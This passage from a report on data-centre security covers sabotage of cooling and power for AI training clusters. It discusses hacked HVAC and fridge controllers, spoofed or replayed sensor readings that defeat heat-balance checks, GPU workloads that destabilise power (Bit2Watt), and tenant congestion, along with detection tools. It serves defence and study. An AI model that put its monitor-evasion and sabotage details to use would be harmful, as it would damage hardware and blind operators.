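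Both manufacturers had fixed the flaws before Claroty published in June 2026. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY*, a May 2025 notice from the US cybersecurity agency, covers what appear to be the same two Vertiv flaws and credits a Claroty researcher with finding them. Vertiv fixed the Liebert RDU101 card in version 1.9.1.2 and the Liebert IS-UNITY card in version 8.4.3.1. CISA (2026) issued a notice on the Trane equipment in March, which covers the Tracer SC and Tracer Concierge as well as the SC+. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28253* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists SC+ version 6.30.2313 as the fix for one of the Trane flaws.

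Claroty warns that a cooling failure could shut servers down and damage expensive hardware, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical HVAC and UPS Vulnerabilities Could Let Hackers Disrupt Data Centers*. A compromised UPS could disrupt everything it powers. Claroty sells protection for this equipment, and its warnings are projections. When CISA issued the Vertiv notice, it knew of no public attacks using those flaws. The warnings are mostly about outages, which an operator would notice at once, but an intruder with the same control over the cooling could instead keep the building slightly too warm for months.

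### The overheated supermarket fridges

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, intruders took control of refrigeration controllers in about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, according to The Korea Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office says they started defrost cycles that never ended and disabled the alarms meant to sound above a set temperature (CBS News, *Iran behind France grocery store refrigerator and freezer hacks, prosecutor says*). Defrosting briefly warms the equipment to melt ice, and Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026) reports that it normally takes only about two hours a day.

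*Hackers heat French supermarket fridges, sparking fires and spoiling food* (Marchandon and Stargardter, 2026) reports that fridges in around 150 Intermarché stores reached up to 50 °C over six hours. The chain estimated its losses at tens of millions of euros. The prosecutor's office counted about twenty fires. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, counted at least 15, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026).

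How the intruders got in is less certain. On the first day, a source close to the prime minister told Marchandon and Stargardter that ANSSI had identified a flaw in software from Danfoss, a Danish company that made many of the controllers. ANSSI's director general, Vincent Strubel, later told a Senate committee that the intruders had not used the published Danfoss flaws. He blamed basic failings, including weak passwords and controllers connected directly to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *Après la cyberattaque des supermarchés, les experts craignent le pire*. His account is probably more reliable, since he spoke on the record and his agency had investigated the attack.

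Iván Pérez, a security specialist, has suggested that the intruders may have used predictable login details. This fits Strubel's testimony, but Știrile ProTV, which reports the suggestion, says nobody has confirmed it.

French authorities blame Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They cite the unit's characteristic methods, the use of Persian, and internet addresses that lead to devices in Iran. Iran's foreign ministry calls the accusation "baseless and biased". Clubic notes that a judicial investigation is not a conviction and that an internet address can be disguised. Similar attacks hit shops in Belgium, Luxembourg and Sweden in November, and refrigeration failures at six US military bases in August led to a US Army investigation. When CBS News reported on the French case, no official had said all these incidents were connected.

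Danfoss said the affected units ran outdated firmware. Alliancy's *Des frigos réglés à 50 °C dans des centaines de supermarchés* (2026) adds that most were models the company no longer supported. *Piratage des réfrigérateurs de supermarchés français* (2026) reports that a survey by the firm IPinfo found 1,331 Danfoss control panels open to the internet in France a few days before the attack, about 85% of them running software with known flaws. But if Strubel is right, updates alone would not have stopped the intruders, because a weak password also works on an updated controller. Taking the controllers off the internet would have blocked this route. Only 316 of the panels were still online on 14 October, so most sites could apparently manage without public access, at least for a few days.

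This was not covert sabotage, because nobody could mistake spoiled food and fires for ordinary wear. But the intruders misused a normal function of the equipment and turned off its alarms through the same controller. In a data centre, somebody could do the same on a smaller scale by making the coolant slightly warmer and raising the alarm threshold, and the staff would see nothing unusual.

### Sudden failure and slow overheating

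Suppose a 100 kW rack and the water inside it take 500 kilojoules to warm by one degree. If the water stops flowing, they warm by a degree every five seconds, and the chips heat up faster. The GPUs' firmware lowers their clock speeds and then shuts them down. The training job crashes, but the shutdown usually saves the hardware, and the operators know immediately that something is wrong.

Slow overheating never triggers that protection. By the Arrhenius relation, with the usual activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip at 70 °C ages about 1.4 times as fast as one at 65 °C, so it ages as much in a year as the cooler chip does in about 17 months. The operator is unlikely to notice this from the chip's speed or by comparing it with neighbouring racks on the same cooling loop, and so has to know the coolant's true temperature and flow.

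### Checking the flow with a heat balance

In a rack cooled entirely by water, the water has to carry away all the heat. Once temperatures are steady, conservation of energy gives

$$Q = m c\,\Delta T$$

Here $Q$ is the rack's power in kilowatts, $m$ is the mass of water flowing through it each second, and $\Delta T$ is the rise in the water's temperature between inlet and outlet. The constant $c$ is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, about 4.18 kilojoules. A 100 kW rack with a 10 °C rise therefore needs

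$$m = \frac{100}{4.18 \times 10} \approx 2.4 \text{ kg/s}$$

Now suppose that the flow meter still reports 2.4 kg/s, but independent thermometers on the two pipes show a rise of 12.5 °C. If the power reading is correct, the true flow is

$$m = \frac{100}{4.18 \times 12.5} \approx 1.9 \text{ kg/s}$$

A fifth of the flow is missing. At the full flow of 2.4 kg/s, water warming by 12.5 °C would carry away 125 kW, which is 25 kW more than the rack consumes. This 25 kW difference is the residual. The water now leaves the rack 2.5 °C hotter than it should, so a chip near the outlet that used to run at 65 °C will run at least 2.5 °C hotter and age roughly 20% faster.

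How small a loss of flow the operator can detect depends mostly on the thermometers, because the temperature rise is a small difference between two readings. Suppose that the power meter has a standard error of 1%, the flow meter 2%, and each thermometer $s$ degrees. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance at a normal rise of 10 °C is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.02^2 + \left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{10}\right)^2}$$

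The table shows the result for three grades of thermometer. The last column gives the smallest loss of flow that would produce a residual of three standard errors.

| Error of each thermometer | Standard error of the balance | The 25 kW residual, in standard errors | Smallest loss of flow detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 2.6% | 9.4 | 7% |
| 0.5 °C | 7.4% | 3.4 | 18% |
| 1.0 °C | 14.3% | 1.7 | 30% |

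Thermometers with an error of 0.5 °C would barely detect the missing fifth, and those with an error of 1 °C would not. Averaging many readings reduces random noise but does not correct a thermometer that always reads half a degree high. Staff can remove most of that error by putting both thermometers in the same water before installing them and recording the difference between their readings.

The balance also needs corrections. Many liquid-cooled racks lose part of their heat to the room's air, so the operator has to measure or estimate that part. Antifreeze in the coolant lowers $c$ by several per cent. Timing matters too, because a rack's power can change in milliseconds while its water takes much longer to warm. In the rack described above, a warming of one degree in ten seconds absorbs 50 kW, which would ruin the calculation. The same warming over ten minutes absorbs only 0.8 kW, so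 averages over ten minutes or more are much safer than instantaneous readings.

A failed balance usually has an innocent cause, such as a dirty flow meter or a drifting thermometer. A technician can measure the flow again with a portable ultrasonic meter clamped to the outside of the pipe. If it shows 1.9 kg/s while the controller reports 2.4, the next step is to read the permanent meter's own display. If the display also shows 2.4, the permanent meter is probably faulty, or somebody has recalibrated it. If the display shows 1.9, the number changed between the meter and the controller. That could still be a scaling error in the controller's configuration, so the operator needs to find out who changed the configuration and when.

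### When several readings are false

A single heat-balance equation can expose a false flow reading only if the power and temperature readings are true. If an intruder also makes the outlet thermometer show a 10 °C rise, the equation will match the false flow reading of 2.4 kg/s, although the real flow is 1.9 kg/s. A false power reading of 125 kW would instead hide the loss equally well.

False power readings are easier to catch. The electrical feed that supplies several racks can have its own meter, which would show 25 kW less than the sum of the racks' readings. The training job's log would also show no extra work to explain the reported increase.

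False temperature readings can be harder to detect, because water from all the racks mixes in a shared return pipe. If one rack in ten loses a fifth of its flow, the total flow falls by 2% and the temperature rise in the shared pipe goes from 10 to 10.2 °C, too small a change for most thermometers to detect. If all ten lose a fifth, the rise reaches 12.5 °C. A thermometer in the shared pipe can therefore reveal an attack on the whole loop, but detecting a fault in one rack requires sensors at that rack. The GPUs' own temperature readings provide another check, because they reach the operator through the servers and not the plant controller, and using them adds no cost.

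An intruder who replays recorded flow, temperature and power readings together will pass the heat-balance check, because the readings were all true when they were recorded. An independent power meter would expose the replay when the load changed, and a watermark on the pump speed could expose it even at a steady load.

The heat balance, like a watermark, does not detect a harmful setting that the sensors report correctly. If somebody raises the supply water temperature by 5 °C, the inlet and outlet both get 5 °C warmer and the difference between them stays at 10 °C. To catch this, the operator has to compare the reading from an independent inlet thermometer with the temperature the engineers approved.

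The same accounting works for backup power. The power entering a UPS must equal the power it delivers plus the power it loses as heat and the power charging its battery. Suppose a UPS delivers 1,000 kW and normally loses 40 kW. If its input rises from 1,040 to 1,090 kW for two hours while its network card reports a full, idle battery, about 100 kWh are unaccounted for. A battery that can carry the load for five minutes holds only about 83 kWh, so recharging can't explain all of it. Either a meter is wrong or the UPS is losing much more heat than usual. With meters accurate to 0.5%, the standard error of the difference is about 7 kW, so a 50 kW discrepancy stands out. Operators should also average these readings, because some computing workloads make the power swing quickly.

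This calculation doesn't show whether the battery would last through a power cut. Heat and heavy use wear batteries out, and the damage can go unnoticed for months because nothing depends on the battery until the power fails. The most direct check is a periodic test discharge under a realistic load.

### Separating the plant's network

In the Vertiv notice, CISA advises keeping control equipment off the internet and behind a firewall, isolated from the business network. Where staff need remote access, it recommends an encrypted connection such as a virtual private network (VPN), but warns that VPNs also have flaws and need updates. NIST's guide to operational technology security, SP 800-82, last revised in 2023, also recommends separate accounts for the plant and office networks. It suggests one-way gateways as well, which would let a data centre copy plant readings to its monitoring system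 without letting commands back in.

For a training cluster, the servers should count as part of the business network. A researcher or AI agent with an account on a GPU server doesn't need to reach a pump controller, so a stolen account there shouldn't provide a route to one.

Contractors are harder to shut out. Coopérative U, one of the French chains, said its shops used Danfoss systems supplied by their refrigeration contractors. CERT-FR, the French government's cyber emergency team, advises owners to restore remote access through a VPN or another protected network, and to use a list of approved contractor addresses only as an emergency measure (Imaz Press, *Cyberattaque contre la chaîne du froid*, 2026). Owners should also check their insurance terms before cutting off the data a contractor receives. A data centre can go further by opening access only to one contractor, for one job and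 a limited time.

Global Security Mag's *Recommandations à destination des acteurs du secteur de l'énergie et de l'eau* carries an ANSSI warning about similarly exposed controls at renewable energy and water plants. One intrusion stopped a wind farm for several hours. A data center operator that depends on a nearby plant for power or cooling water can't fix this alone, but it can ask how the supplier protects its controls.

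### Logs, fixed limits and where to put sensors

After the French attack, Romania's cybersecurity directorate noted that the French alert contained no technical traces for owners to search for. According to Gândul's *Incident de securitate ce vizează vulnerabilități ale unor instalații frigorifice*, the directorate told owners to watch for unauthorised setting changes, suspicious administrator activity and abnormal equipment behaviour. The same advice applies to data centres.

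Changes to settings need the same tamper-resistant logging as server logins, and each entry should record the old setting, the new one, the time and the account. Because a compromised controller may leave changes out of its log, a separate system should also read the live settings every day, including the alarm settings, and compare them with an approved copy. If an alarm is disabled or a sensor stops reporting, that should trigger an immediate warning through another channel.

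CERT-FR advises owners to check a controller's whole configuration, and to reset a compromised controller to factory settings before configuring it again. A data centre operator should save the settings and logs before the reset, as with suspect firmware. The Romanian directorate adds that a reset is not enough if the controller stays exposed to the internet.

A fixed safety limit works even when nobody is watching. It should be a physical device that no network command can override, like the hardware voltage limit that Chen and Oswald recommend for server processors. The fires in France suggest that some of the fridges had no effective limit of this kind. In a data centre, the device could force the pumps to full speed when the water gets too hot, and shut the racks down only if that fails. If it shut them down first, an intruder might use it to cause an outage.

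A fixed temperature limit has to leave room for hot days and repairs, so slight, prolonged overheating can stay below it. A running total of excess temperature over time can help detect it. A repair that leaves the coolant 10 °C too warm for a day adds 240 degree-hours, while a setting 3 °C too high for 90 days adds 6,480. The alarm threshold depends on how much these totals vary in normal use.

The thermometers for the heat balance belong on each rack's inlet and outlet pipes, before the water mixes with water from other racks. They need their own power supply, cabling and recorder, and preferably different administrators. Fitting every rack this way may cost too much. It would be cheaper to put permanent sensors on each cooling loop and use a portable set on racks chosen at random.

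## Bit2Watt: computing workloads that disturb the power supply

Training runs in synchronised steps, which make a data centre's power demand swing. In July 2026 three researchers at Zhejiang University argued that a customer renting GPUs could deliberately cause harmful swings by running ordinary computing jobs. The attack, which they call Bit2Watt, needs no flaw in the power equipment, unlike the controller takeovers that Claroty described. Their measurements show that GPUs can change their power draw very fast, but their most alarming results come from simulating a small and fragile power system.

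### Power swings in ordinary training

An NVIDIA H100 GPU's power draw falls by about 80% within milliseconds when it switches from computing to communicating, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply that smooths such changes. Across a large job, these swings can add up to tens or hundreds of megawatts. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA analysed power readings from a real training job and found that most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second.

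Parts of the grid naturally oscillate at similar rates, so regular swings in a data centre's power draw can build up into a much larger oscillation. Long transmission lines resonate below 1 Hz, and neighbouring generators at about 1 to 2.5 Hz. The shafts of turbine generators resonate from about 7 Hz upwards, and prolonged resonance can crack them. In January 2019 an unstable generating unit in Florida drove an oscillation with a force of about 200 MW until operators took the unit out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could exert a greater force. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that already link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 Hz.

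*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations, at 5 to 30 Hz, within the high-power phase of training. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) says that fast oscillations put thermal and electrical stress on transformers and power electronics.

### What the Bit2Watt researchers measured

*Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) considers a paying tenant who has no special privileges and never touches the power equipment. The Next Web (2026) reports that a leading hardware-security conference has accepted the paper.

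Bit2Watt first measured six GPU models in laboratory workstations. Each could raise and lower its power draw by at least 100 watts, more than a thousand times a second. The readings came from the supply lines next to the GPU, before the workstation's power supply had smoothed the swings.

Bit2Watt also reports a test in a server room with about 100 GPUs, where changing the supply voltage by more than 10% changed the power by only about 1%. Server power supplies hold their power constant, so the current is $I = P/V$. When the voltage falls from 225 to 195 volts, the current rises by about 15%, whereas a simple heater would draw less current. The extra current can pull the voltage down further, which makes the supply harder to keep stable.

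They also tested an inverter, which converts direct current from solar panels or batteries into alternating current for the grid. The inverter was unusually sensitive to disturbances at certain high frequencies.

The most realistic experiment combined these parts in a small power system of about 8 kW, with six GPUs, a UPS, household appliances and simulated solar panels that supplied about 40% of the power. The computers' power supplies absorbed most of the fast variation. The UPS turned some of the rest into slower distortion, and the ripple in its internal voltage rose from 0.45% to 2.82%, above the limit that Ji and colleagues cite. The six GPUs disturbed the small UPS but did not make the power system unstable.

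### What the simulation found

The instability appears in a simulation of 1,000 GPUs on a 1 MW local system in which inverters supply 90% of the power. Total harmonic distortion reaches 46.8%, and the damping ratio falls to −0.27.

Harmonic distortion measures how far a current departs from a smooth wave at the grid's own frequency. Any repeating waveform is a sum of smooth waves, consisting of the fundamental at the grid frequency and harmonics at multiples of it. If $I_1$ is the size of the fundamental and $I_2, I_3, \ldots$ are the sizes of the harmonics, then

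$$\text{THD} = \frac{\sqrt{I_2^2 + I_3^2 + \cdots}}{I_1}$$

The guideline that Ji and colleagues use allows 13% distortion. At 46.8%, the effective current is $\sqrt{1 + 0.468^2} = 1.10$ times the fundamental, which increases the heating in a plain resistance by 22%. Ji and colleagues estimate a similar increase of about 18%, but they overstate the effect when they say that nearly half of the current does no useful work. The extra heating could age cables and power supplies early, though they did not measure any ageing.

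The damping ratio $\zeta$ describes what happens to an oscillation after a disturbance. From one cycle to the next, its size changes by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{-2\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

With 200 manipulated GPUs, the simulated damping ratio is 0.46, and each swing is about 4% as large as the one before. At a ratio of −0.27, each swing is nearly six times as large as the one before. In a real system, swings growing this fast would soon push equipment to its limits or cause protective switches to cut the power.

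### Would a large site behave the same way?

The simulation probably overstates the disturbance a real attack would cause. It assumes that the power draw of all 1,000 GPUs swings in perfect unison, which Ji and colleagues admit is "still a challenge". If the GPUs swing at the same rate but with random timing, their combined swing grows with the square root of their number, so 1,000 GPUs would typically produce about 3% of the swing they produce in unison.

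The simulated load also seems too large. In the printed formula, the load averages 50 kW and swings by 200 kW in either direction, so for part of each cycle the GPUs would send up to 150 kW back into the supply, which real GPUs can't do. The formula may contain a misprint, but if the researchers ran it as written, the simulation exaggerates the disturbance.

The modelled grid connection is also weak, with a 400-volt source and a 5 km feeder, and household-type loads make up about three quarters of the demand. Large data centres connect at much higher voltages, usually through their own substations. Dividing a power swing by the connection's short-circuit capacity, a measure of its strength, gives a rough upper estimate of the resulting voltage change. A 20 MW swing would move the voltage by up to 7% on a 300 MVA connection, but by less than 1% on a 3,000 MVA connection.

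The model's listed components include a UPS and server power supplies, but no extra storage or active filters to absorb the swings. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) stresses that workload, power delivery, storage, protection and grid conditions together determine how a site behaves, so multiplying the 1 MW result up to the size of a large site would be misleading.

These objections apply more to the instability than to the distortion. Even with inverters supplying only 10% of the power, the simulated distortion was 19.6%, above the guideline. A poorly filtered site on a strong grid could still have hot cables or unexplained UPS shutdowns. The paper's most dramatic scenario, in which a European transmission network loses 81% of its load, comes from a separate simulation that starts with a disturbance equal to 2% of the network's load, far more than a single 1 MW system could produce.

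### A microgrid with a battery

*AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks* (Yu, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a data centre load of about 20 kW with solar panels and a battery that absorbs short-term changes in power. The attacker sends demanding requests to the AI service to raise its power use, and also makes small changes to the inverter's control settings. Unlike Bit2Watt, this attack requires access to the power equipment.

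Bit2Watt measures stability by a growth rate $\sigma$, where a disturbance changes in proportion to $e^{\sigma t}$ over $t$ seconds. At one representative moment, the rate was −1.317 with the load attack alone and −0.341 with the inverter attack alone, so disturbances died away in both cases. With both attacks together, the rate was +0.734, which doubles a disturbance in just under a second.

The danger depended heavily on the weather and the load. Over five simulated days, the combined attack could destabilise the system under at least one plausible forecast in 66% of the 7,200 minutes tested. It could do so with at least 90% confidence in only 41 of those minutes.

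This is somewhat reassuring for buffered sites, since the load attack never caused instability by itself. But the load changes here were much slower than Bit2Watt's, and the model used electrical data from a university data centre, so the result doesn't rule out the faster attack. The findings give operators a reason to check the inverter's settings as well as the computing load.

### Why ordinary meters miss fast swings

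By the sampling theorem, a meter that takes $f_s$ readings a second can resolve only changes slower than $f_s/2$, which is 5 Hz for a meter that takes ten readings a second. Faster swings may also appear as slower ones. A 12 Hz swing read ten times a second gives the same numbers as a 2 Hz swing, so an engineer would look for the wrong cause.

Many meters report averages, which can hide a fast swing altogether. Averaging over a tenth of a second shrinks a swing at around 1,000 Hz to less than 1% of its actual size. The table gives the theoretical limit for some common sources of power readings.

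| Source of the reading | Readings per second | Fastest change it can resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Rack power unit, as tested by Ji and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 Hz |
| GPU counter that Choukse and colleagues call reliable | 10 | 5 Hz |
| GPU driver, as tested by Ji and colleagues | 450 | 225 Hz |
| Management controller, as tested by Ji and colleagues | 1,000 | 500 Hz |

The real limits may be lower, because software can poll a sensor more often than the sensor updates. A rack meter that takes one reading per second is too slow to capture most of the power swings even in ordinary training.

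Ji and colleagues trained a simple statistical detector on several kinds of data. The detector had only limited ability to recognise Bit2Watt from routine telemetry, but it did much better with data from sensors that picked up electromagnetic emissions from the power line and the GPU's voltage regulator. They tested it in a laboratory, and a busy data hall has many other sources of electrical noise.

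### Fast metering and job schedules

A power-quality meter records the waveforms of voltage and current and calculates their harmonics. The 50th harmonic of a 50 Hz supply is at 2,500 Hz, so measuring the first 50 harmonics takes more than 5,000 readings a second. A meter that records three voltages and three currents 20,000 times a second, at two bytes per value, produces about 21 GB a day. The meter should therefore analyse the readings itself and keep the raw waveforms only around unusual events.

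A meter on the feeder shows which disturbances reach the shared equipment, and meters on the racks help locate the source. Metering every rack could be expensive, so an operator might start with the feeders and move a few portable meters between racks. The meters should not send their data through the UPS or rack controller they are meant to check.

If 1,000 meters each run one test a second, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per test, the operator gets about 86 false alarms a day. Chiller startups, UPS tests and legitimate training jobs will also cause real disturbances unrelated to sabotage.

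Matching disturbances with the job schedule can narrow down the cause if the meters' and scheduler's clocks are synchronized. If a feeder has ten disturbances in a month, a tenant whose jobs run 30% of the time has about a 1 in 170,000 chance of being active during all ten by coincidence. Even among 200 such tenants, a chance match would be unlikely. But a tenant who runs jobs 90% of the time has a 35% chance of matching all ten, so a match would be weak evidence. Moving that tenant's job to racks on another feeder is a better test, because the disturbance should move with the job if the job is the cause.

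Even after identifying the job, the operator doesn't know whether the customer meant to make power swing, since an honest customer's badly tuned training code can do the same. The matching also gives a cloud provider more detail about its customers' work, which some customers may not accept.

### Ramp limits and energy storage

NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs can limit how fast their power draw rises and falls, keep it above a set floor, and hold it there for a while after the work stops. NVIDIA says this gives the grid time to respond, since generators can take one to 90 minutes to follow a jump in demand. Staying above the floor wastes energy, and in a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, a floor at 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%.

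Even with the highest floor and short peaks of up to 110%, power can also still vary by 20% of its rated value. In a 100 MW job, that is 20 MW, too much for a utility that allows only 10 MW. Neither Choukse and colleagues nor Ji's team tested the feature against Bit2Watt's much faster changes.

Software can fill the dips with extra calculations instead. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that such a program completely removed the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. A similar program by Choukse and colleagues slowed training by less than 5%, but it used many processor cores and needed the customer's cooperation. A malicious tenant wouldn't cooperate, so to prevent deliberate swings, the provider needs to set the limits itself and log every change to them.

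Energy storage wastes far less energy because it charges during the dips and discharges during the peaks. *EasyRider* proposes a power supply that turns a sudden 80% drop in power at the rack into a gradual change at the grid over tens of seconds. The main drawbacks are the extra hardware and the rack space it needs. Covering a half-second dip of 80 kW takes 40 kilojoules of storage, but spreading a permanent 80 kW drop evenly over 40 seconds takes 1,600 kilojoules. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU ramp limits for the rare starts and stops.

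Ramp limits and storage work without identifying a culprit, so they cause no false alarms in the usual sense, although they also burden honest tenants. Storage can also hide a suspicious load from the feeder meter, and constant cycling may wear the storage out. An operator should keep some metering on the server side of the storage and track the storage's condition.

Choukse and colleagues propose, as a last resort, a system that monitors for dangerous frequencies, slows the GPUs and, if that fails, disconnects them. A false alarm could stop a legitimate training run, and an attacker might deliberately trigger the system to stop one. Slowing one job for a few seconds is a much safer first response than cutting power to a row of racks.

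### Slowdowns caused by another tenant

A tenant can also slow a neighbour's training without disturbing the power supply. Programs on the same server share its main memory and the link between its processors, so heavy traffic from one program can delay another's. Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson (2026) tested this on two university clusters in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Congesting Distributed AI Within the Host Network*.

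The damage depended on where the victim kept its data. A model that read from main memory lost up to 58% of its throughput. One that kept its data on the GPUs was unaffected by memory congestion, but lost up to 33% when the link between the processors was congested, and only 7% on the newer cluster. A third kind of model took up to 3.3 times as long to train.

Four other attempts had no effect. In one of them, the cluster's monitoring stopped most runs for using the GPUs inefficiently, although it was not designed to catch sabotage.

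These figures are probably higher than a real tenant could achieve. The researchers ran attacker and victim inside the same job, which bypassed the cluster's limits on each job's resources. Customers training large models also often rent whole servers, so no other tenant shares the machine. The risk is greater on shared university clusters and on cloud servers divided between customers.

The processor's performance counters, which measure delays inside the server, can help find the cause, but no single counter is enough. Memory congestion multiplied one read delay by about 7.6 on the older cluster, but the model that kept its data on the GPUs still ran at full speed, so an alarm based on that counter alone would have been false. When the link was congested instead, that read delay stayed about the same for the model that used main memory, but a write delay rose from about 31 to 266 nanoseconds.

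An operator should therefore look for a longer training step together with an unusual delay, and then rerun the job on a server with no other tenant. If the slowdown disappears, sharing the server caused it, though the neighbour may have had a lot of legitimate work. Eriksson Kling and Gunnarsson call minimising such false alarms a major challenge. They suggest limiting each tenant's share of memory bandwidth, which would restrain both careless and malicious neighbours but could also slow honest jobs that need more.

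## How operators find failing hardware in large AI fleets

Hardware in a large training cluster fails every day, so damage by a saboteur could easily pass for a routine failure. Operators have built tools to deal with these failures that can find one bad GPU among thousands, and defenders can use the same tools as a starting point for detecting sabotage. Most of these tools compare machines with each other, so they don't detect a fault that all the machines share.

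### How often hardware fails

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3, which used up to 16,384 GPUs and stopped 466 times in 54 days. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports that 419 of the stops were unexpected and that hardware caused 78% of those. That is nearly eight unexpected stops a day, or at least 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers.

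*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Lablup's much smaller cluster had 17 failures in 55 days, or 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 to 230 critical failures a week in an Alibaba Cloud cluster with on the order of 1,000 servers, or roughly 14 to 33 a day. Alibaba Cloud's rate looks far higher, but it counts repair tickets, some of which may not have stopped any job, while Meta counted interruptions to a single job. An operator therefore needs to judge its failure rate against its own records, kept in the same way for months, rather than another company's figures.

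Newer GPUs can fail more often than older ones. Dong and colleagues found that an H100 GPU fails after about 200 days on average, compared with 400 for the older A100. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100. The H100s in that study had 2.4 times as much memory, which could explain much of the increase. An operator that upgrades its GPUs should expect more failures even if nobody tampers with them.

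The mix of causes also changes without sabotage. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, GPU memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions and devices on the PCIe bus, which connects parts inside a server, caused 18%. PCIe problems had been negligible in the previous version of the job. Cooling accounted for only two of the 678 interruptions, so ten more cooling failures would stand out, but ten more memory failures probably would not. Slow overheating is harder to spot because it would probably appear as failed memory or processors.

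Failure rates for network links vary even more. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure within half an hour, even if each link lasted five years on average. But *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that only 0.057% of such links fail each month at Alibaba. In a cluster of that size, that would mean about two failures a day, compared with the 55 implied by a five-year average life.

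Local conditions can explain large differences in link failures that might look like sabotage from the numbers alone. Microsoft found 35 times as many defective links in tropical data centres as in those at higher latitudes. In one new Alibaba cluster, links failed 10 to 20 times as often as usual because construction work had contaminated the optical fibres and connectors.

Many faults also disappear before anyone finds the cause. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large ByteDance jobs and 73% in a separate study of 256 GPUs. But *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that many failures at IBM needed repair by the manufacturer.

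Slow hardware is common too. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs suffered fail-slow faults and finished 35% late on average. *MCCL* reports that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average and that faulty hardware can slow a job for much longer.

### What each reading reveals and misses

Operators collect hundreds of readings from each server. The table lists the main ones.

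| Reading | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Blocked heat sinks, weak coolant flow, hot spots in the building | Hot spots away from the sensor |
| Power | GPUs that do less work than their utilisation suggests | Wrong results, and wasted work that uses normal power |
| Clock throttling | GPUs slowed by heat or a power limit | Slow memory, links or software |
| Corrected memory errors | Memory that is starting to fail | Errors in calculation |
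| Uncorrected memory errors | Memory that has lost data | Errors that the correction code mistakes for smaller ones |
| Link errors | Dirty fibres, failing cables, congested switches | Links that run slowly without errors |
| Step time | A slowdown of the whole job | The machine responsible, wrong results, early ageing |

No single measurement reliably reveals every kind of hardware failure. Lablup compared 751 measurements before and around ten GPU failures and found none that stood out consistently across failure types. In ByteDance's records, a degraded PCIe link always produced a surge of network messages signalling other machines to stop sending data, but it disturbed the GPU readings in only 8% of cases. GPU memory errors showed up far more often in processor and GPU activity than in network traffic.

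Normal readings also vary with the job. A GPU temperature of 70 °C is normal if the clock runs at 1,800 MHz but suspicious at 1,350 MHz, because a chip should be cooler at a lower clock speed.

Corrected memory errors are a useful early warning. On Microsoft's A100 servers, the GPU replaced failing memory rows with spare ones. Of the servers with one to ten such corrected errors, 5.6% had slowed down, compared with 83.3% of those with more than ten.

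Companies have built several systems that diagnose faults from these readings. They tested these systems on accidental faults and on faults their own engineers injected, but never against an adversary trying to avoid detection. The accuracy figures below therefore don't show how well the systems would detect sabotage.

### Minder: the machine that behaves unlike its peers

ByteDance's *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) looks for a faulty machine while a training job is running. The machines in a well-balanced job do nearly the same work at the same time, so their readings should rise and fall together. Minder relies on this similarity because normal readings vary too much between jobs for one rule to identify faults in all of them.

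Every eight minutes or so, Minder takes the last 15 minutes of readings from each machine. It checks one kind of reading at a time, starting with those most sensitive to faults. A small neural network removes noise from a window of a few seconds and summarises it as a list of numbers, $z_i$ for machine $i$. Minder then adds up each machine's distance from all the others:

$$D_i = \sum_j \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

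Minder marks the machine with the largest total as a suspect if the total, adjusted for the number of machines, exceeds a threshold. It then moves the window forward and repeats the comparison. If the same machine remains the suspect for four minutes, Minder alerts the engineers, and the cluster replaces the machine.

Deng and colleagues evaluated Minder on real faults from jobs that used between four and more than 1,500 machines. About 90% of its detections were correct, and it found 88% of the faults. A check took 3.6 seconds on average, whereas engineers had needed more than half an hour to find a faulty machine by hand. Without the four-minute rule, only 76% of the detections were correct, because brief fluctuations caused false alarms.

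Almost all the test cases involved a single faulty machine, as do 99% of the faults at ByteDance. A network switch restart can take 32 of 600 machines offline at once, and Minder can hardly identify them because the disturbance spreads to the rest of the job within milliseconds and Minder gets only one reading a second. Deng and colleagues say they rarely saw gradual decline before a fault, so their results provide little evidence about slow damage.

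ByteDance was probably already using Minder in 2024, when a server in the Goku project reportedly produced wildly wrong numbers. Minder might not have flagged the server, because it monitors how busy a machine is, not whether the machine's results are correct.

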